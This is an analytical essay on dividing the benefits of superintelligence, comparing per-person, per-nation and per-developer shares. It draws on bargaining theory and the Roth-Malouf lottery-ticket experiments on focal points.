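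This proposal applies the per-person rule to all of humanity, and it came from a man whose company would receive a full share under the per-developer rule. But it was an aside on a podcast, and eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reports that he called it a "crazy idea" and had only a portion of the world's AI capacity in mind. If that portion were a tenth, the division of the other nine tenths would matter far more, and he did not say who would get them. A trillion tokens is also a fixed amount rather than a share of total capacity, so if capacity grew a thousandfold, the allowance would shrink to a thousandth of its original share.

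*Splitting the Sun Equally*, an online essay, avoids that problem by dividing a flow of energy. Each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, about 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity now uses. Anyone whose solar panels collect more than their own share must rent the difference from other owners. Owners list their prices in a database, and the state matches each collector with the cheapest unclaimed slice. A company might, for example, receive a bill for $283 with thirty days to pay. The essay's model is Alaska, which pays residents an income from its oil. The essay proposes equal shares because humans may find it hard to earn a living in an economy of spacecraft around the Sun, and a share of the energy would let them benefit from that economy's growth.

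The author concedes that the scheme may assume a unified human government, and that starting it early would be a mistake because a company that collected a tenth of the Sun's light today would harm nobody and make its products very cheap. The scheme also covers only one star, so companies could escape the rent by moving to another. The author welcomes such moves because settling several stars would make extinction less likely, but the equality would hold only within the Solar System.

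### When equal shares can be sold

Critics of Plan A's epilogue have concentrated on what happens after claims are broadly distributed. One objected that if people could freely sell their claims, ownership would come to match the distribution of wealth just before superintelligence, and would stay that way permanently. The critic cited Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

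*If the stars were given out today*, a short calculation based on a bank's wealth report, illustrates how unequal a division by current wealth would be. The 39.5 per cent of people with less than $10,000 own 0.5 per cent of the world's wealth, while the 1.5 per cent with more than $1 million own 47.5 per cent. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an equal division among 8.3 billion people gives each about 2.4 galaxies. A division by current wealth gives members of the poorest group about 3 per cent of one galaxy on average, or about an eightieth of an equal share.

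Trade might not go that far, because buyers have to pay. The calculation puts total wealth at $450 trillion, of which the richest 1.5 per cent own about $214 trillion. If they spent all of it, they could pay everyone else an average of only about $26,000 per claim. Somebody who receives $1.6 million a year from Plan A's dividend would have little reason to sell 2.4 galaxies for $26,000. If the buyers' assets grew 200-fold, the most they could pay would rise to an average of about $5.2 million per claim. One reader of the plan also doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

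So the objection depends on how little most people would accept for their claims. They might accept very little, since a distant galaxy pays its owner nothing for millions of years and a house is useful now. The danger is greatest soon after the handout, before anyone knows what a claim is worth. The supplement suggests a possible waiting period before people may sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. Buyers also might not get to keep claims they bought very cheaply. Another commenter expected that whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and cancel the trades, or shoot down the owners' probes.

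The critic who cited Russia wanted to make the claims inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. Many legal systems already forbid the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic thought the case was even stronger for galaxies, because a mind running on a computer needs energy for every year it exists. The owner of a thousand galaxies might therefore live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The critic also suggested allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leaving each shell of space beyond that to a future competition or vote.

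A ban on sale would stop some trades that both sides want. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss when a state should give people assets instead of cash. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most human work, including through robots.) One reason to limit sales is that people may save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working. Another is that concentrated ownership may harm people who took no part in the sale, since the wealthiest owners of self-replicating machines could use them to gain political power. This second reason justifies limits even if every seller fully understands the bargain.

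Such limits would be hard to enforce. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes renting and never mentions selling, but it foresees solar companies requiring job applicants to lease them their slices cheaply. People could thus lose the use of their shares while still owning them.

Tradability may also make equal shares acceptable to the parties to a settlement. A billionaire who would refuse to hold one eight-billionth of space forever might agree to start with it if he expected to buy more. Someone with no savings might sign the same document believing that it guaranteed equality. They would agree on the words "equal shares" while expecting very different outcomes, and the quarrel would return when the selling began. The critic added that people who expect wealth to buy galaxies have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains, which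 is the same jockeying that the supplement warns against.

### Every human, or every citizen

Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over capital, the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, because the state owns shares on their behalf and can act as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns assets directly, votes as a shareholder and keeps collecting dividends wherever the company moves. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a piece of equipment that they can switch off, so that people could withhold capital much as workers now withhold labour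 in a strike.

Control matters to people who fear that governments will stop paying citizens whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho take this fear seriously but think it may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports large groups, such as the elderly, whose labour it does not value highly.

All these schemes provide equality only among the citizens of a single state, as did Altman's first detailed plan. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed taxing companies and land and distributing some of the proceeds to every adult US citizen through an American Equity Fund. By 2025 he was talking about eight billion people, but he was no longer describing a tax that any particular government could collect.

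| Proposal | What it divides | Who receives a share | Can the recipient sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's dividend | Income tied to computing power | Citizens, apparently of the United States | It is money to spend |
| Plan A's space claims | Reachable galaxies | Every human | Yes, perhaps after a wait |
| Altman's tokens | Part of the world's AI capacity | Every human | Yes |
| *Splitting the Sun Equally* | The Sun's energy output | Every human | The essay describes only renting |
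| Universal basic capital | Company shares and other assets | Citizens of one state | Yes, unless the state restricts it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets the state owns | Citizens of one state | No, the state holds the assets |

In this table, who receives a share depends on which institution would pay. Proposals that use an existing tax system cover that country's citizens, while those that cover all of humanity rely on institutions that do not exist. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, argues for a worldwide dividend in an essay whose title, *The Missing Institution*, refers to this problem. The pattern is only weak evidence about focal points, because none of the proposals was written on behalf of a state or had to win a rival's acceptance.

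Private gifts can also be limited to one country. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) describes Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX wealth to American children and a Public Benefit Fund that the AI company Anthropic planned to seed with 5 per cent of its shares. Diamandis estimates that together they amount to roughly two days of American pay.

A national fund can own foreign companies, so it could distribute profits made abroad. India could buy shares in American AI laboratories and pay the dividends to Indians, as long as the laboratories sold shares and India could afford them. But each country's fund could buy only what its savings allowed, so people in different countries would receive very unequal amounts even if each country divided its dividends equally among its citizens.

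An older argument for sharing across national borders is based on risk. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a 2020 book chapter, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argued that everyone alive during the transition should get some share of the benefits, as compensation for the danger the builders exposed them to. A farmer in Tuvalu faces that danger as much as an engineer in California does. The argument supports a share for every human, but not necessarily an equal one. They also called for a fair amount of continuity with existing expectations, which favours those who already own a lot.

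### Shares that rulers hold

Even a worldwide plan that counts people equally needs a rule for who holds the shares. One critic worried that an agreement like Plan A would let China do whatever it liked with a fraction of the universe, perhaps one proportional to its population, and so give a dictator power over as many as 10^52 future people. A division by population would give China about 17 per cent, and the critic fears that the government would hold all of it. An equal division between the two governments that made the deal would give China 50 per cent.

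Choosing between a sovereign wealth fund and universal basic capital raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Either could give citizens equal benefits, but a ruler who controls the fund can stop the payments. Plan A would leave some of these decisions to each country. Astral Codex Ten predicts that every country with AI systems would either give them its own values or let companies and individuals choose the values, and that the systems would then bargain over any conflicts. A Chinese citizen's influence could then depend on a decision by the Chinese government that would not bind Americans.

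Another reader of Plan A objected that giving shares directly to individuals would put large parts of the universe in the hands of religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender replied that people once fought constant wars over religion and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals. One fanatic with an eight-billionth of the universe can also do far less harm than one dictator with a sixth of it, and the fanatic's neighbours hold shares of their own.

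All of this assumes that somebody can protect the shares, and some sceptics doubt that property rights would survive superintelligence. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that courts and police would not work across space, because news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies. It develops an idea, mentioned briefly in the space governance supplement, that every probe sent to another star should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". This would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, and would not let a probe leave a settled system unless it carried a copy of the nightwatchman. It would also prevent acts that could destroy the universe or create suffering on an enormous scale. To enforce these rules, it would need to stay stronger than everyone else in the system. It might also collect taxes for public goods.

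Under such a system, people would still have to share influence over a superintelligence even if space were privately owned, because somebody has to write the nightwatchman's rules and decide how to change them. Forethought gives the example of a new prohibition that takes effect everywhere if everyone votes for it, but leaves open how people should decide on prohibitions in general. Forethought would probably oppose such a system without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow code. A government that wanted to do as it liked in its own galaxies would have good reason to resist that code, even if it accepted equal shares of space.

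## Equal shares per developer and the problem of the list

The per-developer rule needs a list of developers. One possible list is the six companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An equal division among them would give each firm a sixth of superintelligence. The single-page accord does not itself propose any division, and instead asks companies with the most advanced models to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

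The list came about partly by chance. According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped gather support for it, which may explain why a chipmaker signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD, another chipmaker, came to the White House that day but did not sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The list shows who was willing to make a voluntary promise with no penalties. If signing had secured a sixth of the future, everyone there would probably have signed.

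### Five lists of developers

Other lists of leading developers name different companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, also had six members in mid-2025, but its *Membership* page names Amazon and Microsoft where the accord has Nvidia and xAI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, from unnamed sources, that those three companies plan their own standards body, which may provide a shorter list.

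Two international lists are longer. The sixteen companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, two firms from South Korea and two from the United Arab Emirates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 full signatories in August 2025, several of them small firms with no prospect of building a superintelligence. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

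| List | Firms | Share of each | Joint share of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned standards body, 2026 | 3 | 33.3% | 100% |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | 16.7% | 50% |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | 6 | 16.7% | 50% |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| EU code of practice, August 2025 | 26 | 3.8% | 11.5% |

Google's share would range from a third to a twenty-sixth, depending on the list. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear on all five lists, so someone guessing which developers a stranger would name might well start with them. Meta, xAI and every Chinese laboratory would reject a list that stopped there. The per-nation rule has less of this problem, because the United Nations settled its membership long ago for other reasons.

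A written test of who qualifies would help only a little. The Forum asks for evidence that a firm can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a company that mainly runs other people's models might pass. It also requires a firm to acknowledge publicly that such models carry risks and to disclose its guidelines for managing those risks. These requirements are reasonable for a safety group, but they would exclude a reckless developer, which is the one the others most need in a settlement.

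Nvidia is hard to place on the list for a different reason. It does train models, but its leverage comes mostly from selling chips to other developers. If controlling something the others need earns a share, then TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses, have claims about as strong as Nvidia's. If only training a leading model counts, Nvidia may have to come off the list.

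### For and against paying the racers

The per-developer rule requires only the few parties that can race or stop to agree. Having fewer parties also makes a settlement easier to check, since six projects form 15 pairs that might have to check on each other, compared with 18,528 pairs among 193 states. Unlike the per-person rule, the per-developer rule also offers each project enough to make stopping attractive.

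Equal shares per developer are more attractive to the leading project when the race is close. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning if nothing goes wrong, but that the race may end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. If it values a share in proportion to its size, it will prefer a guaranteed sixth only when it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 58 per cent, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.58) is roughly one sixth. A project that gives itself a one in six chance of winning will prefer the guaranteed sixth at any risk of catastrophe. A leader might accept a sixth at a lower risk than 58 per cent if, like most people, it cared much more about getting some of the future than about getting all of it.

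Because equal shares favour weak projects, they also encourage people to start new ones. A seventh project that qualified would receive 14.3 per cent of the whole, even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning the race or did not want to win, and each of the first six would lose 2.4 percentage points. Every new project also adds a group that might neglect safety, so the rule would reward people for increasing the danger that the settlement is supposed to reduce.

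The parties could limit the list to developers that qualified by a past date, so that starting a new project would not earn a share. But a project that became capable after that date would get nothing under the agreement and would have strong reason to race. An open list would keep such projects inside the agreement but encourage more of them to start. In either case, existing members would be tempted to set the standard for joining just above their nearest rival's capability.

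The rule also leaves out almost everybody. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom considers one reason to worry less about this, which is that a slightly generous person who ended up with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by donating 0.1 per cent. He gives this argument little weight, partly because people may behave differently after such a change, and partly because the promise may not seem realistic enough to reassure anyone beforehand.

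### Staff, shareholders or the host state

A share for OpenAI or Google has to belong to somebody. The employees have one claim to it, since a project cannot continue if they all leave. If a project with 1,000 staff held a sixth of the total and divided it equally among them, each would receive about 1.4 million times as much as under the per-person rule. In a forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one contributor suggested that the first employees of a laboratory should take fixed salaries and no stock. Another asked why the employees would agree, since they usually approve major decisions. The first contributor then accepted the idea of a contract under which each of the largest owners gives up some power only if the others do too.

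Bostrom's open global investment model builds on company law, which favours shareholders over staff. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. He argues that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution invented for the purpose, and that foreign elites who own part of an American project have less reason to sabotage it. He regards the existing arrangement as a rough approximation of his model, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, although insiders keep the controlling stakes.

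The model gives people influence in proportion to what they invest, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did for its member states. It does not divide anything equally between projects. Bostrom also allows shares that earn the same profit to carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, class A, B and C shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes respectively. If a company issued 90 class A shares, nine class B and one class C, the owner of the C share would collect 1 per cent of the profits and cast about 85 per cent of the votes. Anyone in the world might buy class A shares, but he suggests limiting B and C to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and offering some C shares to key parties as founders.

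Bostrom's case for the model rests on a comparison with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. World stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96. The per-person rule scores 0, so these figures show only that the model is more equal than a very unequal alternative. Bostrom grants that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He hopes that governments, charities and religious organisations would buy shares for them, and suggests limiting any one foreign country's ownership to perhaps 20 per cent.

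One participant in the forum discussion objected to the windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view had made a catastrophe more likely. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by the time of the discussion it was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. A defender of the model replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, that confiscating their gains would break a system of cooperation that already works, and that governments could still tax the very largest fortunes more heavily. The objection is stronger against a settlement that adds a per-developer rule to the shareholders' existing property, because that would be a new reward for taking part in the race.

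Equal shares per developer would also distort investment. Suppose two firms on a list of six are worth $10 billion and $1 trillion. A 1 per cent stake costs $100 million in the first and $10 billion in the second, yet each carries a claim to one six-hundredth of the total. Investors would rush to buy into the weakest firm on the list, and then to fund new firms that might get onto it.

The state where a project operates has a claim too, because it can take the project over. Bostrom notes that the American government can already, among other powers, make defence companies fill its orders first and block foreign investors. He wants the host government to promise not to nationalise AI companies, and suggests backing the promise with hardware. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages.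 A large majority could then shut down the data centres if the host broke its promise, but no country could do so alone.

If host states held the shares, the per-developer rule would become an odd version of the per-nation rule. On the Seoul list, the United States would receive 9 of 16 shares, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates two each, and Canada, China and France one each. The Emirates would get twice as much as China because two firms in Abu Dhabi signed the safety document and only one Chinese firm did.

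A commenter on a fictional history of the years to 2040 predicted that China, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would divide the universe among them, perhaps with Taiwan and a British company or government institute. He thought the American laboratories would have robot armies and would supplant their own government. The story's author doubted this, because politicians are good at recognising threats to their power and one government would face several competing laboratories. The commenter did not suggest that the shares should be equal, but if those six parties did share equally, the three American laboratories would hold half. If instead the American government took over all three and counted as one party, there would be four parties and the United States would hold a quarter.

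### Splitting and merging

An equal division between organisations gives them a reason to split. If one of six firms becomes three, there are eight units, and its owners' share rises from 16.7 per cent to 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Each of the other five firms falls to 12.5 per cent. In general, when one of *n* units splits into *k* pieces, its share goes from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1), which is always larger if there was already another unit. If all six firms split into three, there are 18 units and the owners of each original firm again hold one sixth, but they have three times as many of each other's projects to inspect.

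Each piece of a split firm would still have to qualify for a share. A firm with barely enough computing power to build a superintelligence could not divide that power among three companies and still qualify, but a leader with plenty to spare could. Splitting to gain shares would therefore most help the leader, which needs it least. Splits also happen for other reasons. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, so a rule that would once have given OpenAI one share would now give one to each company.

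If two of six firms merge, their combined share falls from 33.3 to 20 per cent, and each of the other four rises to 20 per cent. This is a problem because some mergers would make the world safer. Bostrom notes that a developer with rivals close behind may be unable to pause for safety work, and he discusses two remedies, buying competitors out and forcing a merger. He adds that some AI companies have promised to step aside and help a competing project in certain circumstances. Under the per-developer rule, a company that kept such a promise might lose its share.

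A merger doesn't reduce the number of shares if only one of the firms was on the list. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, which Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* describes as now part of SpaceX. When officials later met the signatories to set deadlines, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed SpaceX in place of xAI, and the number of signatories was still six.

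The per-nation rule has the same weakness. The 27 members of the European Union hold 27 of 193 shares, or 14 per cent, but if they became one state they would hold 1 of 167, or 0.6 per cent. If the United States broke into its 50 states, they would hold 50 of 242 shares, or 20.7 per cent. When the great powers were planning the United Nations, the Soviet Union asked for a seat for each of its republics and obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which gave it control of 3 of 51 votes in the first General Assembly. Still, a company can create a subsidiary in an afternoon, while a new state needs recognition from existing ones, which may take decades.

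### Proportional shares and Harsanyi's paradox

Economists have studied this weakness in claims problems, where there is too little money to pay everyone what they are owed, as in a bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $120 and owes $100 to each of three creditors. An equal division gives each $40. If the first creditor transfers half of his claim to a cousin, an equal division among the four creditors gives each $30, so he and the cousin collect $60 between them. A proportional division pays 40 cents for each dollar owed, so he and the cousin would get $20 each, which together is the same $40 he would have received without the transfer.

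The game theorist Barry O'Neill showed in 1982 that, given some further conditions, proportional division is the only rule under which claimants can never gain by merging or splitting their claims. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2007) studied, more generally, when a group can increase its total by shifting claims among its members. Their result covers bankruptcy, cost sharing and income redistribution, and again leads to rules based on proportional division.

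For AI projects, the claim might be computing power or money invested. A firm with 30 per cent of the computing power would then receive 30 per cent of the total, however many subsidiaries it had. But the theorems take the claims as given, and developers can enlarge theirs by buying more chips. The proportional rule would stop developers from setting up extra companies to gain a larger share, but it would encourage them to build more data centres, which is probably worse. It would also treat chips equally instead of developers, though few people would think that chips deserve equal treatment.

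Splitting can help even when no formal rule counts the parties. John Harsanyi, whose symmetry assumption Schelling had attacked, described what he called the joint-bargaining paradox. Three people can divide $120 if they all agree and otherwise get nothing. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each $40. If two of them agree to bargain as one party, the solution gives $60 to the pair and $60 to the third person. Each member of the pair drops to $30 because the two now have one veto between them instead of one each. The result is a paradox because one would expect people to gain by joining forces, as workers do in a trade union.

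Unions usually gain because joining forces also changes what happens if talks fail. Suppose the pair could secure $60 without the third person, who would still get nothing alone. Only the other $60 is open to bargaining, and the pair takes half of it, for a total of $90 instead of the original $80. The pair gains from merging whenever it could secure more than $40, a third of the total, without an agreement. Two laboratories that together could win the race might therefore merge and demand more, whatever the per-developer rule offered them. Two that would still be far behind after merging would do better to stay separate, so that each keeps the power to refuse. A firm that splits on paper gains no extra power to refuse if the others can see that the same person controls all the pieces.

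### Borders, mergers and copies of people

The per-person rule passes this test easily at first. If India broke into 28 countries, its people would still hold 17.8 per cent between them, and if all the AI companies merged, nobody's share would change. The rule already gives each group a share proportional to its number of members. A person can't be divided to gain extra shares, and raising children is too slow to be a good way of influencing a negotiation.

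Digital minds would change this. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), pointed out that minds running on computers could reproduce about as fast as people can copy software, which makes both equal votes and equal incomes hard to sustain. If one such mind counted as a person and doubled every day, it would have about 8.6 billion copies after 33 days, and more than half of all shares. The computers would cost a great deal, but each new share would help pay for the next copy.

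A reader raised the same objection in a discussion of *AI 2040*'s proposals for space, after a suggestion to hand out more distant regions in later rounds. The reader said people might clone themselves before each round, or secretly raise large numbers of offspring who shared their aims. The reply was that all the clones of one person could count as a single claimant, and that forcing one's values on offspring who aren't clones might violate the universal rights already in the plan.

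Counting clones together would stop people from gaining shares by simple copying, since a thousand copies would each get a thousandth of one share. But it would be hard on a copy that had lived separately for a century and now had little in common with the others. Somebody would also have to decide how much a copy must change before it becomes a new person, and people who wanted more shares would produce minds just beyond that line.

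The parties could avoid most of this by giving shares once, to the humans alive on a chosen day. Deciding who was alive that day would be much easier than deciding which companies could have built a superintelligence. But a single handout leaves nothing for people born later, and further rounds for them would bring back the incentive to copy.

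## Equal tickets or equal money: bargaining experiments with two equal splits

In a 1979 experiment, the economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf reproduced the dispute over units on a small scale. They gave pairs of students 100 lottery tickets to divide. Each ticket added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning their own cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ in size. If the players did not agree before time ran out, neither won anything. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes this experiment and a sequel.

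Suppose one player can win $20 and the other $5. An equal division of the tickets gives each a 50 per cent chance, which is worth $10 on average to the first player and $2.50 to the second. An equal division of the expected money gives 20 of the 100 tickets to the first player and 80 to the second, because 20 per cent of $20 and 80 per cent of $5 are both $4. The second division lowers the total expected winnings from $12.50 to $8.

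An equal split of tickets depends only on who is bargaining, while an equal split of money also depends on the size of each player's prize. The per-nation and per-person rules differ in much the same way when states negotiate, because the per-person rule also depends on each state's population. A share of a given size is worth less per head in India than in Tuvalu, just as a ticket is worth less to the player with the $5 prize, so India has a similar reason to ask for more shares.

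Roth and Malouf used tickets because people who bargain over cash may differ in how much risk they will take, and a nervous player may accept a poor offer. A player who can win only his prize or nothing wants as many tickets as possible, however he feels about risk. Nash's theory uses only the players' preferences over the possible agreements, so it treats the two players as identical. It predicts a 50-50 split of the tickets whatever the prizes are, and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

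### Who knew which prizes

The students sat at separate terminals and exchanged typed messages and offers with anonymous opponents. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so equal money meant 75 tickets for the player with the smaller prize. That player got an average of 49 tickets in the eight pairs where each player knew only his own prize, and 67 in the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes. The average of 67 combines two kinds of agreement. Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that when informed players had unequal prizes, their agreements tended to cluster at equal tickets and equal money.

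Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each knew at least his own. Depending on the game, neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both players also knew the other's prize. In half the games this arrangement was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. To make it so, the experimenters gave both players the same instructions, which stated who would learn what. In the other half, the instructions said only that a player might or might not learn his opponent's prize.

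The table combines the clusters that Roth reports with the disagreement rates in *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford teaching slides.

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | No agreement, common knowledge | No agreement, not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50-50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50-50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50-50 and 20-80 | 19% | 33% |
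| Both players | 50-50 and 20-80 | 17% | 26% |

Equal money became a focal point if and only if the player who stood to gain from it knew both prizes. Whether the $20 player also knew them made no difference. A second equal division therefore became focal only when someone knew both prizes and had a reason to bring them up.

The $20 players seem to have understood this. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) describe the games in which only the $20 player knew both prizes and the $5 player knew this. The $20 player could have revealed his prize but usually refused. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most settled for 50-50, the only equal split they could calculate. Players who simply wanted to be fair would have had no reason to hide their prize.

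### When the second split caused disagreement

Most pairs agreed even when two equal splits were available. The lowest rate of agreement in the table is 67 per cent, and the other three conditions with two clusters range from 74 to 83 per cent. The second split raised disagreement mainly when pairs lacked common knowledge. With common knowledge, the simple average of the disagreement rates is 17 per cent with one cluster and 18 per cent with two. Without it, the average rises from 12.5 to 29.5 per cent.

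Crawford says disagreement was most common when both players knew enough to use more than one norm, or when it was not public who knew what. The rates suggest more narrowly that a second norm added little disagreement unless players were also unsure what their opponents knew. In the condition with 33 per cent disagreement, a $5 player would tell his opponent that his own prize was much smaller, and the opponent couldn't check. The $5 player couldn't tell whether the opponent's disbelief was honest or a bargaining ploy.

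On this evidence, a dispute between the per-person and per-nation rules should be easier to settle than one over which projects count as capable of building a superintelligence. Everybody can look up India's population and the United Nations' membership, and everybody knows that the others can too. An AI project's real capabilities are partly secret, and a project would claim to be close to superintelligence whether or not it was.

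The $5 players who knew both prizes did not end up better off on average. They got more tickets when they reached agreement but did so less often, and Roth found that the two effects cancelled out. For example, a player who gets 50 tickets per agreement and fails to agree 12.5 per cent of the time averages about 44. If the failure rate rises to 29.5 per cent, he needs 62 tickets per agreement to do equally well. Pressing for equal money therefore didn't hurt the $5 players on average, but it left the $20 players worse off, because they reached fewer agreements and got fewer tickets from each.

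### Why equal chips did not catch on

The players might have responded to the prizes because one of two people can use any figure that differs between them as an argument. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining* (1981) by stating the prizes in chips. Each player knew how many chips his own prize contained and what they were worth in money. In the most relevant condition, he also knew how many chips his opponent's prize contained but not their value, and the experimenters blocked any message that would have revealed it.

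A player with fewer chips could now make the same argument that a player with less money had made in 1979. If his prize was 100 chips and his opponent's was 300, he could ask for 75 tickets to equalise their expected chips. Players could also send equivalent messages and offers, with "chips" in place of "dollars". The experimenters expected players with fewer chips to get more tickets, as Roth and Schoumaker (1982) recount in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*. But agreements stayed close to 50-50 and did not differ significantly from those of players who knew nothing about their opponents' prizes. When players also learned what the chips were worth, agreements moved towards equal money as before.

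So a division can be equal, easy to calculate and profitable to one side without becoming focal. Crawford explains the results with a ranking of norms that players share, in which equal money comes first, then equal tickets, then equal chips. Players use the highest-ranked norm that their information allows. Money ranks above chips because people compare incomes outside the laboratory but have no reason to compare holdings of an experimenter's chips there. A later paper, *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining*, also describes equal money earnings as a consistently powerful focal point.

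This favours people and nations, which are already familiar units, over AI developers. An equal division by computing power might sound as arbitrary as equal chips. But the per-developer rule has an advantage when the developers themselves are negotiating, because it gives each party at the table one share, as equal tickets did.

Equal splits of chips were also much more common when players were dividing the chips themselves. In Roth and Malouf's sequel, pairs shared out chips worth 1 cent each to one player and, in some games, 3 cents each to the other. When players knew only the value of their own chips, most divided the chips equally. Another 12 pairs knew both values and played four games each. Of their 48 results, 23 gave the players exactly equal money and only 2 gave them exactly equal numbers of chips. Most of the rest fell in between.

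Players in that experiment failed to agree in 7 of 184 games, or 4 per cent, and Roth and Malouf found no significant difference between conditions. In an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975), which Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs sat face to face and divided 60 chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each received 40 cents, rather than dividing the chips equally.

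Two equal divisions are therefore serious rivals only if people see them as similarly legitimate. A chip that can be exchanged for one cent or three is just an awkward kind of money, so players probably saw little reason to count chips once they knew the values. People may consider an equal chance of winning fair in itself, which could explain why equal tickets remained a rival to equal money. The per-person and per-nation rules look more like tickets and money than chips and money, since each has long-standing institutions and sincere defenders.

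### Roth's theory of two focal points

In *Toward a Focal-Point Theory of Bargaining* (1985), Roth proposed that disagreement arises when each player insists on the focal point that favors him. As Crawford describes the model, each player's only choice is whether to hold out for the focal division he prefers or accept the other one. If both hold out, their claims add up to more than 100 tickets and they get nothing.

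The $20 and $5 prizes show how this produces a disagreement rate. The $20 player can demand 50 tickets or settle for 20, and the $5 player can demand 80 or settle for 50. Suppose each gets what he asks for if the two claims total no more than 100 tickets. In one equilibrium, each player randomises between his two options in the proportions that leave the other indifferent between his own two.

1. The $20 player is sure of 20 tickets if he gives way. If he holds out, he gets 50 only when the $5 player gives way. The two options are equally good if the $5 player gives way 40 per cent of the time and holds out 60 per cent, because 0.4 × 50 = 20.
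2. The $5 player is sure of 50 tickets if he gives way, and gets 80 from holding out only when the $20 player gives way. These are equally good if the $20 player gives way 62.5 per cent of the time and holds out 37.5 per cent, because 0.625 × 80 = 50.
3. Both hold out with probability 0.6 × 0.375, so they fail to agree 22.5 per cent of the time.

In general, if equal money would give *h* tickets to the player with the smaller prize, the disagreement rate in this equilibrium is (*h* − 50)² / (50*h*). The rate is zero when the prizes are equal, because the two focal points are then the same. It is about 8 per cent with prizes of $20 and $10, and about 43 per cent with prizes of $20 and $1. Disagreement should therefore rise as the focal points get further apart.

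The model's predicted disagreement rate of 22.5 per cent is close to the simple average of 24 per cent in Roth and Murnighan's four conditions with two clusters. Crawford also judges the model's rates to be near those observed. But the model predicts no disagreement when there is only one focal point, and between 8 and 20 per cent of pairs in such conditions failed to agree. It also does not explain why common knowledge matters so much. A larger experiment, published by Roth and others in 1988, found that the model, in Crawford's words, "does not fully explain" how disagreement varies with the circumstances.

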